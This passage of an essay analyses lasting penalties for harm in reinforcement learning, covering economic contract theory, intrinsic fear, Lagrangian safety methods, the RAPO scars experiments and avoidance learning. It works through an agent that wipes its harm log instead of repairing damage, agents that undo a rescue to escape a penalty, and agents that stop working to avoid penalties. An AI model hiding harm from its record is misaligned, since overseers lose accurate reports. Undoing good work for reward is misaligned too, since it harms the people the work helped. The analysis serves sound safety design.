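Economic theory seems to offer a better argument for lasting penalties. In 1985 William Rogerson showed that when an employer can't observe how hard someone works, the best contract makes later pay depend on earlier results. A bad first year should lower pay in the second year too.

Georgiadis, in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems*, sets out the proof. Let u(w) be the worker's satisfaction from a wage w, and u′(w) the extra satisfaction from slightly more pay. After some first-year result, the employer could take a little satisfaction away in the first year and give the same amount back in the second. The worker's total stays the same, so they work just as hard. If the change saves money in either direction, the contract wasn't the best one. The best contract must therefore satisfy

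1/u′(w₁) = E[1/u′(w₂)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the two years' wages and E is the average over second-year results, given the first. If second-year pay ignored the first-year result, the right side would be the same after every first-year result. First-year pay would then have to be the same too, and the worker would have no reason to make an effort in the first year.

Spreading the difference in pay over both years saves the employer money because big swings in pay hurt the worker, and the employer has to pay extra to make up for them. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of pay, good and bad first years are equally likely, and the employer wants total satisfaction over two years to be 22 after a good first year and 18 after a bad one. If the whole difference falls in the first year, satisfaction is 12 or 8 that year and 10 in the second year either way, and total pay averages 204. If the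 employer spreads the difference, satisfaction is 11 in both years or 9 in both years, and total pay averages 202.

If satisfaction equals pay, both contracts cost 20 on average, so spreading saves nothing, and the equation becomes 1 = 1 for any contract. The same is true of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises its expected return. A large loss on one step counts the same for it as an equivalent series of small ones, so Rogerson's argument gives no reason to spread out its penalty. The argument would apply only if the designers had built in an aversion to risk.

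Even risk-averse people can spread some of the cost of a fine over time themselves, by paying it out of savings. Dilme and Garrett explain that Rogerson's contracts depend on controlling the worker's savings, and that a series of short contracts can often match a long one if the short ones can specify how much the worker saves.

Memory can also be useful when a worker is indifferent to risk but has little money. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* (2012) analyses this case over two periods. The employer can't fine someone who has nothing, but can make the second period less rewarding after a failure. The robot that can quit is in a similar position, since all it has to lose is its future pay. However, the worker puts in less effort in the second period after a failure than after a success, because the employer has used some of the future reward as a penalty and has less left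 to motivate them with.

### Repairing the harm or hiding it

A lasting charge also gives the robot a reason to make amends, which a fine it has already paid doesn't. Suppose a repair removes one harm from the record, starting at the next step. Under the charge of 0.5N, the robot will make the repair if it loses less than 4.5 by doing so. If it has hurt three workers and loses 2 on each repair, it will make all three, since each saves it 4.5. Under the flat charge, it saves nothing until it has cleared its whole record. Three repairs would lose it 6 and save it 4.5, so it makes none.

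Being able to repair harm reduces how much an agent loses by causing it. If the robot can make the repair on the step after an accident, it loses 2 for the repair and 0.5 for a single penalty charge. After discounting, the total loss is 2.25, half of what it was without repair, so the risk of an accident lowers the shortcut's expected return by about 0.23. This reduction is reasonable if the repair leaves the victim no worse off, but not if the accident breaks someone's foot.

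Hiding the accident is worth just as much to the robot, because N stays down either way. If repairing the damage lowers its reward by 2 and wiping the log lowers it by 1, a planner that maximizes only its reward will wipe the log. A one-time penalty creates this incentive only until it is applied, but a lasting penalty renews it on every step, because erasing an old harm always avoids another 4.5 in penalties. Memory that the robot can edit is therefore a poor place to keep the record of harms.

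Punishing cover-ups may not be enough to make honesty the better choice. Suppose a robot with a clean record causes an accident, and wiping the log works 80% of the time. The designers would have to add a penalty of more than 13 for a failed attempt, but a robot that can quit doesn't have that much to lose. Owning up leaves it with a future worth 4.5. Wiping the log is worth 6.2 even if discovery would take everything it has, because the robot has an 80% chance of keeping a future worth 9 and gives up only 1 to make the attempt.

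*Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2010) shows that harsher penalties for repeat offenders can be optimal when offenders learn to escape detection. If the robot learned from its first accident how to keep half of its later ones off the record, the designers would have to double the penalty for the next harm just to keep the shortcut at 0.45. They would probably do better to store the log where the robot can't access it.

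### Undoing the good along with the harm

An agent may also undo useful work to end a continuing penalty if the penalty applies to any change the agent makes, not only to harm. The penalties that Krakovna and colleagues studied compare the present situation with a baseline that counts as no change, and subtract an amount proportional to the difference from the agent's reward at every step.

The simplest baseline is the starting situation, which makes the agent responsible for everything that happens afterwards, whoever does it. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting situation can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

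An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But the baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another environment, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the vase counts as a difference for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

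Suppose the agent receives a one-time reward of 3 for saving the vase and a penalty of 0.5 per step from the next step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it leaves the vase safe, the discounted penalties add up to 4.5, for a total of −1.5. If it puts the vase back on the next step, the penalty is only 0.45, for a total of 2.55, so the agent does best by saving the vase and then letting it break.

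A stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would not reduce the penalty. To catch delayed damage, such as when the agent places a vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later, the method must also predict what will follow from each action if the agent does nothing more.

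A one-time penalty removes good reasons to undo things as well as bad ones. If the warehouse robot is penalized only when it opens a gate, it has no reason to close the gate after passing through. A continuing penalty would give it one. Offsetting becomes dangerous when the penalty treats a rescued vase and a broken foot alike as changes. A penalty for harm alone gives the robot no reason to undo a rescue, but someone must specify in advance what counts as harm. Krakovna and colleagues hoped a general measure of change would avoid that work.

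## Do penalties that remember prevent repeated harm in experiments?

A robot that plans perfectly gains nothing from a lasting penalty, but it never forgets that injuries are penalized. The case for some kind of memory is stronger for agents that learn with neural networks, because they can forget this.

### Agents that forget disasters

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies the deep Q-network, an agent whose neural network estimates the return from each action in each state and trains on a store of past experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of the disaster make up less and less of that store, and the network's estimates of the danger become less accurate. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the training data along with the disaster. The agent then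 has the accident again and relearns to avoid it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to maintain its learned avoidance of them.

Adventure Seeker is a very simple game designed to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and can step left or right. Standing higher earns more reward, but a player who goes too far falls off and the game ends. The solution is to climb and then turn back near the top. The deep Q-network learned this quickly, but with more training it began to always move right and fell off the hill.

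Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a second network called a fear model. After each disaster, the states from the last few steps go into a danger store that the agent never empties, and the earlier states go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each store and learns to predict the chance of a disaster within a set number of steps. The agent subtracts that chance, multiplied by a "fear factor", from the value it is learning for the action.

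On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Results were mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster. The fear model raised the score in all three and reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids. In Seaquest, the agent scored much more but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points.

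The timing of the warning also mattered. When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a fear model that reacted only five moves before the pole fell was too late to help. Training more often on past disasters didn't improve on the ordinary agent either. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning which situations lead to disaster, not just from keeping the disaster in memory.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward this caution can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the loss in average reward is at most the fear factor times ε. With ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 for the fear factor of 0.5 used in Atari. The guarantee is much weaker for Adventure Seeker, where the factor of 40 allows a loss of up to 0.4.

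Intrinsic fear preserves a lesson rather than imposing a lasting cost. If engineers copied the fear model into a second robot that had never had an accident, both robots would receive the same penalty in the same place. Research on fear signals continues, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), but Lipton's experiments support them only as a way to reduce forgetting.

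### Charging an agent for where it has been

A visitation-based penalty depends on whether, or how often, an agent has entered a given state. It is easier to apply than a penalty based on harm because it doesn't require a record of who was hurt.

One version penalizes agents for getting stuck. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots on tasks where some mistakes, such as pushing an object off a table, can't be undone without outside help. Their method, PAINT, replaces the reward with a number slightly below the worst ordinary reward for as long as the robot is stuck. For example, suppose the worst ordinary reward is 0, and the replacement is −0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays stuck gets a total discounted reward of −10.

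A person has to identify the irreversible states but doesn't have to label every step. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find where the change happens by checking the middle of a recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. In a maze task, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. The robot also uses a classifier trained on these labels to determine when to request help. In object-handling tasks, robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

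This penalty lasts while the robot is stuck and ends when someone resets the scene. It would apply to a warehouse robot that tipped over in an empty aisle, but not to one that broke a worker's foot and drove on. It can also apply too broadly. In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as safe but marked every other region as a trap, including places the robot could have left. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage because the robot had no need to go there, but it could become a serious handicap if the goal moved.

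In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Dupty, Guo and colleagues penalized language-model agents for revisiting states. These agents often repeat a failed action until they run out of steps, or walk back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. During training, each time an observation exactly repeats an earlier one from the same episode, the agent loses a fortieth of the reward for success. The record of past observations resets with each episode.

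The penalty also teaches the agent to avoid actions that can't work. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, failed actions tend to produce the same message. After the first failure, the agent is therefore penalized for any failed action, even one it hasn't tried before.

To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model that differed only in whether they received the penalty. They then tested both in rooms that neither had seen:

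| Measure in unfamiliar rooms | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 62% | 37% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Episodes in which the agent finds the target object | 65% | 86% |

The experiment is good evidence that a penalty with a memory can reduce repeated errors, but it compares only one trained agent of each kind, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The benefit may also depend on the setting. In ALFWorld, repetitive actions fell from 45% under a rival training method to 12% with the penalty, but in WebShop, a simulated online shop, they fell only from 43% to 41%.

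It would work poorly as a penalty for harm, though. An agent that broke ten different vases and received ten different messages would lose no reward, while one that went back to check on an injured worker would lose reward if the worker's condition hadn't changed.

### A price that adds up past violations

Many safety methods already keep a running total of past harm during training. Designers set a limit on harm, and the agent maximizes its reward minus a price times the harm it causes. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier and has the symbol λ (lambda). A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes it as a learned price of violation. After each round of training, the method updates it:

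new λ = old λ + α × (harm − limit), but never below zero,

where α (alpha) sets the size of the adjustment. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out, this makes the price a running sum of past violations.

Suppose the warehouse allows two injuries per round of 1,000 trips, and α is 0.5:

| Round | Injuries | Price during the round | Price afterwards |
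|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

This makes the robot's reward non-stationary, meaning that the reward for the same action in the same state changes over time. A trip that gains 3 and injures someone has a reward of 3 in round 1 and −5.5 in round 4, so the robot's estimates from early rounds are out of date. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) notes that these shifting targets can make learning unstable. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead makes the multiplier part of the state.

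The table also shows why the penalty overshoots. It keeps rising as long as injuries are above the limit, so it is highest just as they reach the limit, and the robot then becomes too cautious. The penalty falls slowly because a round can't have fewer than zero injuries. Offsetting the excess of eight in round 1 takes four rounds without injuries. If the designers set the limit at zero, the penalty could never fall. Once the penalty has fallen far enough, the robot becomes careless and the cycle can start again.

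Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such cycles in simulated robots and traced them to the reliance on a running sum. They added two terms to the penalty, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. This damped the cycles and greatly reduced violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that estimates disturbances as they occur and starts with a loose limit that tightens gradually, so early violations raise the penalty less. In their tests, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%.

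The basic rule is still in use, for example in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). But the improvements came from relying less on accumulated violations and more on the agent's current behavior. This makes sense if the multiplier is meant to find the right size of penalty, which depends on the task and the limit, not on how many injuries happened before the method found it. Once engineers freeze the policy at the end of training, they can discard the multiplier, and the robot is no longer penalized.

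A single penalty weight is also the same at a blind corner as in an empty loading bay. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network to set a separate weight for each state. They found that such networks can spread the penalty to safe places near a hazard. A network can also lose the penalty for a place that is still dangerous because the agent has stopped going there, the same problem Lipton and colleagues found in 2016. The remedy in the 2026 paper adds a penalty that responds immediately to current violations and trains the network towards a calculated target weight. The added penalty needs care, since *CSPO* (2026) warns that related methods can still raise the weight too aggressively and oscillate.

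### A penalty with nothing to earn

An agent can avoid any penalty for its actions by doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026) showed in *RLVP* that this can make training fail. They trained a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. In one version, the model lost reward for every faulty step and gained nothing for finishing a proof or making progress. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. Three versions that rewarded progress or valid steps, with no penalty, kept working in every run.

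Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Adding a reward for progress to the penalty let one of three runs recover to full success, but the other two still collapsed. The trap can also appear when there is a task reward but the rules are badly chosen. In a simulation of airline customer service, a rule requiring the agent to confirm before taking certain actions led it to stop taking them.

Li and Shi got much better results when they combined well-chosen penalties with a reward for the outcome. In one test, a small model worked in a computer's command line, where it could delete files or destroy a database. With the full method, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model completed only about one in ten tasks under either method, so the test can't show whether a more capable agent would have to complete fewer tasks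 in order to avoid harm. The full method also rewards the agent for following the rules and shows it a few examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

These penalties apply when the agent takes the harmful action. Some of the rules consider recent events, such as one against repeating a request that someone has just refused, but none penalizes the agent after the episode ends. The large drop in harm is therefore evidence that designers can prevent a good deal of repeated harm without a lasting cost. The collapse illustrates a risk of imposing a lasting cost on the warehouse robot. If an injury lowered the reward for later deliveries so much that they were no longer worth making, the robot would have the same reason to stop working as the model that gave up on proofs.

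### Scars in the environment

The most direct test of a lasting record of harm is Hiremath's Regret-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which marks places where harm has happened with lasting "scars".

The experiments use simulated networks of 50 to 1,000 nodes, which can represent users of a recommendation system. An item starts at a few nodes and spreads randomly along the links. The agent can release it aggressively, moderately or conservatively. Between 15% and 25% of the nodes form a sensitive community, and the harm from reaching them shows up only 50 steps later. The system then divides the harm among the sensitive nodes that were active at the time.

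Each node has a harm trace G and a scar H, which the system updates at every step:

- **Trace:** new G = 0.9 × G + 0.5 × the node's share of the harm.
- **Scar:** new H = H + 0.05 × (G − 0.3) if G is above 0.3, and otherwise no change.

Suppose ten sensitive nodes stay active. The total harm is then 1 per step and each node's share is 0.1, so its trace rises towards 0.5. The trace takes nine steps to pass 0.3, so a brief accident leaves no scar. After about 120 steps the scar reaches 1. While the trace is still near 0.5, the system gives the node a weight of about 0.08 when deciding where the item goes next, compared with 1 for an unharmed node. Once the trace has faded, the scar alone keeps the weight at about 0.14, as in the warehouse aisle.

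Under these settings, a larger harm can leave fewer scars than a smaller one. The total harm can't exceed 1, however many nodes share it. If 20 sensitive nodes stay active, each one's share is only 0.05 and its trace never rises above 0.25, so none of them gets a scar. The harm in Hiremath's experiments must usually have been concentrated enough to avoid this problem, but a designer who copied the settings might run into it.

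### The exposure, washout and replay test

Hiremath tests whether the same harm happens twice. During exposure, the item spreads for 500 steps. It is then inactive for a 200-step washout while the traces fade. Before the replay phase, the system resets the visible situation and erases the agent's own memory, leaving only the record in the environment. It then releases the same item for another 500 steps. The agent's policy stays frozen throughout.

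The main score is re-amplification, which is the item's widest reach during replay divided by its widest reach during exposure. A score of 1 means that it spread as far the second time as the first. The results for networks of 250 nodes, averaged over ten networks with 20 episodes each, were:

| Version | Re-amplification | Return during replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on reward alone | 1.08 | 100% |
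| Agent with its own memory, erased before replay | 1.00 | 95% |
| Agent that can see traces and scars, with normal spreading | 0.98 | 96% |
| Shield that blocks risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| RAPO | 0.33 | 82% |
| RAPO with the altered spreading switched off during replay | 0.91 | 82% |

RAPO therefore cut the second outbreak to a third of the first and lowered the return by 18%. The last row is the best evidence for how it works. The agent and scars are the same as in the row above, but the scars no longer affect where the item can go, and almost all of the outbreak comes back. Hiremath also found that RAPO still worked when the system could alter only the most likely destinations, or only those near the sensitive community.

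In the last row, the return stayed at 82% even though the altered spreading was off. If the alteration had caused the loss, as Hiremath says, the return should have recovered. The agent may instead have learned a less productive policy while training among the scars.

### How much the test was bound to show

Hiremath proves what the paper calls a no-go theorem. If the environment responds to the same actions in the same way both times, the policy is frozen, and the agent's memory starts out blank, then each outcome is as likely in replay as in exposure. Both phases begin in the same situation, so the agent has the same chance of taking each action in both, and therefore the same chance of reaching each next situation. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

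This is correct, but the result depends mostly on the test conditions. The agent with its own memory scored 1.00 because Hiremath erased that memory before the replay. Its score is therefore no evidence that an ordinary agent, which could remember the first outbreak or learn from it, would cause a second.

The agent that could see the traces and scars could have released the item more cautiously the second time without contradicting the theorem. It didn't, because its training objective penalizes the current trace and any growth in the scars, but not the size of existing scars. After the washout, the traces are almost zero. With normal spreading, an old scar changes neither where the item goes nor the penalty for a new scar, so the best policy doesn't depend on it. The warehouse robot ignored its past injuries for the same reason when each new one added the same amount to its charge. An objective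 that penalized harm more heavily in places that already had a scar might have given a different result.

The score is also a poor measure of total harm, because it divides the second outbreak by the first. An agent that let the item reach 300 people and then 100 would score 0.33, which looks much better than the 1 scored by an agent that let it reach only ten people each time. The shield's 0.78 is also puzzling, since a shield that applied the same rule in both phases should have scored about 1. A fairer comparison would let an ordinary agent keep its memory and continue learning during the washout, and would count the harm in both phases.

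RAPO also, unusually, attaches the cost to the network rather than to the agent. The scars remain when operators replace the agent, but they no longer affect an agent that moves to an unscarred network. An agent loses some return only because of where it works. This can be a sensible way to protect a network, but it is closer to restricting access to a dangerous area than to holding an agent accountable.

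All the evidence comes from simulated networks with a known sensitive community and a harm signal that the experimenter defined. A real platform would have to recognise the harm and trace it to the right region, and investigators often get that wrong. Hiremath recommends that people review the records and be able to reverse them.

### How long a scar needs to last

Permanent scars can go on restricting an environment after the danger has passed, so Hiremath also tested scars that fade slowly. These gave a re-amplification of 0.38, close to the 0.33 for permanent scars. How far this supports letting lasting costs end depends on how quickly the scars fade, but Hiremath doesn't state which retention rate, between 95% and 99.9% per step, produced the 0.38.

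The difference over the 200 steps of washout is enormous. The last column of the table shows how likely the system is to choose a node that had a scar of 1, relative to an unscarred one, if only the scar affects the choice:

| Share of the scar kept at each step | Share left after 200 steps | Relative weight at the start of replay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (permanent) | 100% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.19 |
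| 99% | 13% | 0.76 |
| 95% | Less than 0.01% | 1.00 |

At the fastest rate, the environment would be back to normal before the replay began. New scars couldn't form for at least 50 steps because the harm signal arrives that late, and by then the item might already have spread widely. So the score of 0.38 probably comes from a rate near 99.9%, which would have left most of each scar in place. If so, the experiment shows that a scar works while it lasts. To find out how soon a scar could safely fade, Hiremath would have to repeat the test with longer washouts, because at 99.9% a scar still has about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps.

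## When does avoiding past harm become a trap?

A permanent scar can keep an agent out of a place long after the danger has gone. An agent that learns from its own results can get stuck avoiding something in the same way, even without a scar. Once it decides an action isn't worth the risk, it stops trying it, so it never gets the evidence that could show the decision was wrong.

### The hot stove effect

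Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Denrell and March explored whether ordinary learning could produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to character.

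Avoiding past harm can become a trap when an agent underrates an action, because it then stays away from the action and gets no results that would correct its estimate. Learning corrects overestimates better, because the agent keeps choosing the action and the results bring its estimate down.

Avoidance can bias an agent's beliefs even when it is only partial, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose an agent samples an option twice, and the payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, it takes ten more samples. Otherwise it takes one more. Across many such agents, the final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% of the agents end up with a negative average. A bad start counts for more because fewer samples follow it. If the first two payoffs average −1, one more sample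 brings the expected average only to −0.67, but if they average +1, ten more samples bring it down to 0.17.

Giving more weight to recent results doesn't remove the bias. Ideal Bayesian agents, which allow for how little evidence they have, are right on average. But Denrell proves that in a standard case most of them still end up with estimates that are too low, balanced by a few high ones. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it does the most damage to an agent that stops sampling.

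### How early luck decides

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 2 nine times out of ten and a loss of 10 the other time, for an average of +0.8. The safe action always gives 0. An agent tries the risky action until the average of its results so far turns negative, then switches permanently to the safe action.

An agent leaves if it causes a harm in its first five tries, because its successes have earned it at most 8. The chance of at least one harm in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, so 41% of agents have left by the fifth try. An agent that causes its first harm on the sixth try has already earned 10, so it breaks even and continues.

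If a lasting cost adds 10 to every harm the agent remembers, each harm counts as 20, and a single one in the first ten tries drives the agent away. By the tenth try, 65% of agents have left, compared with 46% without the lasting cost, even though the true average is still +0.8.

Luck doesn't explain all of that difference. With a surcharge of 10, the risky action averages −0.2 in the agent's accounts, so even an agent that knew the exact odds would refuse it, and every agent leaves sooner or later. A surcharge of 4 is more revealing, because the action is still worth taking at that price:

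| Surcharge per remembered harm | Average including the surcharge | Agents gone by the tenth try | Agents that ever leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | 46% | 56% |
| 4 | +0.4 | 54% | 78% |
| 10 | −0.2 | 65% | 100% |

This is path dependence, a lasting difference in behaviour that comes from the order or luck of early events. Suppose two identical agents are each due to get nine successes and one harm in their first ten tries. If the harm comes third, the agent's average drops to −2 and the agent leaves. If the harm comes eighth, the average is still +0.5, and the agent finishes its ten tries with the correct average of +0.8.

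Designers could easily miss the damage because accident figures improve as agents leave and stop causing harm. But agents that have left also earn nothing, while those that stay earn 0.8 per try. In the long run, a large group of these agents averages about 0.36 per opportunity without a surcharge and 0.18 with a surcharge of 4.

### Animals and people that keep avoiding

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades as avoidance learning, which means learning to prevent an expected bad outcome. In experiments by Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne, a light signaled a coming shock, which a dog could escape by jumping over a barrier. Dogs learned to jump as soon as the light came on.

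It wasn't obvious what rewarded the dogs for jumping, since nothing follows a successful jump. In *Avoidance learning*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) review the best-known answer, Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory. In this theory, the dog first learns to fear the light because shocks follow it. Then it learns to jump away from the light, and the relief from fear is the reward.

But Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne reported in 1953 that the jumping didn't stop when the fear did. Soon after training, the dogs were jumping before their bodies showed any sign of alarm, yet they went on jumping for all 200 test trials. Temporarily blocking the jump with a glass barrier didn't stop every dog from jumping later, either. Fear may be needed to start avoidance, but habit can keep it going, so the result is relevant to machines that feel no fear.

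Avoidance can fade by itself if the animal sometimes reacts late. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) describe an example in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*. Rodents at first received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on and couldn't avoid it. The experimenters then switched off the shock and, at the same time, let the rodents jump over a barrier. Within about 20 trials, the rodents were jumping much sooner after the light came on. They continued to do so for many more trials, so they seldom found out that waiting was now safe. But occasionally one jumped late and nothing happened, which made waiting slightly less frightening. After 270 trials, the rodents were staying past the moment when the shock used to arrive.

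A simulated learner behaved the same way. When the modellers then took away its option to jump, it had to wait, and it learned that the shock had gone. Therapists do something similar in exposure with response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients enter a situation they fear without doing what they normally do to protect themselves. In the simulation, blocking the jump only had to weaken the learned fear enough for the learner to start gathering its own evidence again.

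People's avoidance often doesn't wear off the way the rodents' did. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that an anxious person may treat an uneventful experience as a near miss. For example, someone who fears ridicule in coffee shops goes to one, feels anxious, and concludes that something bad almost happened, so the safe visit adds to the fear. A robot could make a similar mistake if its software recorded every trip past a worker as a near miss.

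*Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) tested whether removing fear also removes avoidance. Twenty people watched a lamp on a screen. Blue light meant a shock was coming, and over eight blue trials they learned to cancel the shock by clicking a button. The experimenters then took away the button and the shocks for another eight or twelve blue trials, until people rated the blue light as fairly safe. When the experimenters brought the button back, many people started clicking it again.

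That is weaker evidence of a trap than it looks. Clicking had no downside, so anyone who saw even a tiny chance of a shock had good reason to click. Vervliet and Indekeu also describe a more convincing experiment with hungry rats. The rats could press a lever for food or stand on a platform that protected them from shocks but had no food. Their fear died away after the experimenters removed the platform and switched off the shocks. When the platform returned, the rats stood on it again, even though this meant giving up food.

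### Fear that adapts

Still, an agent would not necessarily do better without fear. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that had to find a goal worth 1 on a grid where some squares caused pain worth −0.1. Each agent had one system that learned the value of every action from rewards and punishments together, and another that learned only from punishment and pushed the agent to withdraw. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, set how much the second system influenced the agent's choices.

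Agents with ω fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain over 1,000 episodes than those with ω fixed at 0.1, but they took more steps to reach the goal. Agents with ω fixed at 0.9 did badly on both measures because they lost track of the goal and wandered. Mahajan and colleagues then tied ω to a running average of how surprising recent results had been. These agents began cautiously and became less cautious as they learned. They were almost as safe as the agents with ω fixed at 0.5 and much more efficient.

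A second simulation shows how a fixed level of fear restricts what an agent learns. A T-shaped maze had a reward of 0.1 at one end and a reward of 1 at the other, but every path to the larger reward caused at least 0.5 worth of pain. After discounting, the larger reward was still slightly better, and an agent with no fear system went to both ends about equally often. Agents with higher levels of fear went for the larger reward less often and never properly learned the value of the squares leading to it.

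The fear system is close to a lasting cost, since it counts pain that the first system has already counted, and later rewards can't erase its memory. It is useful in these simulations because it protects an agent that hasn't had time to learn. This supports imposing an extra penalty early and reducing it as evidence comes in, which is nearly the reverse of a penalty that starts after an accident and stays.

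But surprise is an imperfect guide to when fear should fade. In the first simulation, ω settled at 0.42, not zero, because one move in ten went astray at random. An agent that knew the exact odds of the risky action in the lock-in example would still be surprised by individual results forever. Tying fear to the agent's uncertainty about the average result would be better, because that uncertainty falls with every try.

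Mahajan and colleagues also looked for adaptive fear in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch a jellyfish or pull back, and the wrong choice often brought a shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, shocks were random in the first half of the experiment and avoidable in the second. A model in which fear fell as uncertainty fell fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with constant fear. But simple measures of behaviour showed no significant effect. Uncertainty also only went down, so the experiment can't rule out that people just relaxed with practice.

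If the model is right, some anxiety and chronic pain may come from not reducing fear once the world becomes predictable. A person who won't bend an injured back, for instance, can't discover that bending no longer hurts. Mahajan and colleagues propose helping such patients recognise what they can control, instead of just training them to be less afraid.

### What carries over to artificial agents

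The sampling problem applies fully to artificial agents, because it does not depend on feelings. Some of the learning theory also applies. Many reinforcement learning systems have a "critic", which learns how good each state is, and an "actor", which uses the critic's estimates to learn what to do. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that this division resembles Mowrer's two factors.

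But artificial agents can be worse off than rodents, because they may never make careless mistakes. A robot that always picks the route with the highest estimated value will never enter the aisle by accident and find that it is safe.

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) makes avoidance permanent by design. Its algorithm, A-learning, rules out an action in a given situation the first time it produces a bad signal there. Ameloot was worried about actions whose results come in long runs, such as 800 rewards of 5 followed by 800 losses of 10. An ordinary agent with a fixed learning rate would switch between favoring and avoiding such an action forever, whereas A-learning rules it out at the first loss. The algorithm is guaranteed to keep any course of action that never leads to a bad signal.

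A warehouse may have no such course of action. If every route carries a small risk, a robot using A-learning would stop using the aisle after one accident there, stop using the long way after an accident there years later, and then have no route left.

Avoidance can also spread to places where nothing happened. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups, and one symbol was then paired with a shock. People pressed a button to avoid shocks when they saw that symbol or others from its group, even though the others had never come with a shock. Similarly, a robot whose map labels 50 places "narrow aisle" could start avoiding all 50 after an accident in one of them. That would be sensible if the narrow aisle caused the accident, but wasteful if the cause was spilled oil.

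Designers therefore have to watch for agents that forget a real danger and for agents that keep avoiding one that has gone. A fear model like the one in intrinsic fear prevents the first failure but not the second, because it can't detect when a danger has gone.

### Forgetting and retesting

Forgetting is the right remedy when the world changes. Suppose each aisle in the warehouse has a 1 in 200 chance of being rebuilt on any given day. After 139 days, there is about an even chance that the aisle the robot learned about has been rebuilt. The robot's estimate should drift back towards what it would assume about a new aisle, at a rate set by how often aisles are rebuilt. This drift has to depend on elapsed time, because if old results lose weight only when new ones arrive, the estimate never changes once the robot stops going there.

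If the robot forgets, it will have to relearn any danger that hasn't changed, perhaps by hurting someone. In a world that never changes, the right rate of forgetting is zero. The lock-in example is set in such a world. Its agents go wrong because their sample is small, so they need more data.

An agent that has given up on the risky action can find out whether it was wrong by retesting the action, say on one opportunity in 100. If the action causes harm three times in ten, it averages −1.6, so the retests lose 0.016 per opportunity. If the action is as good as in the example, staying away loses 0.8 per opportunity, 50 times as much. Retesting is slow, however. An agent that was harmed on its first try needs five successes in a row to bring its average back to zero, which takes about 500 opportunities. A surcharge of 10 doubles that to about 1,000.

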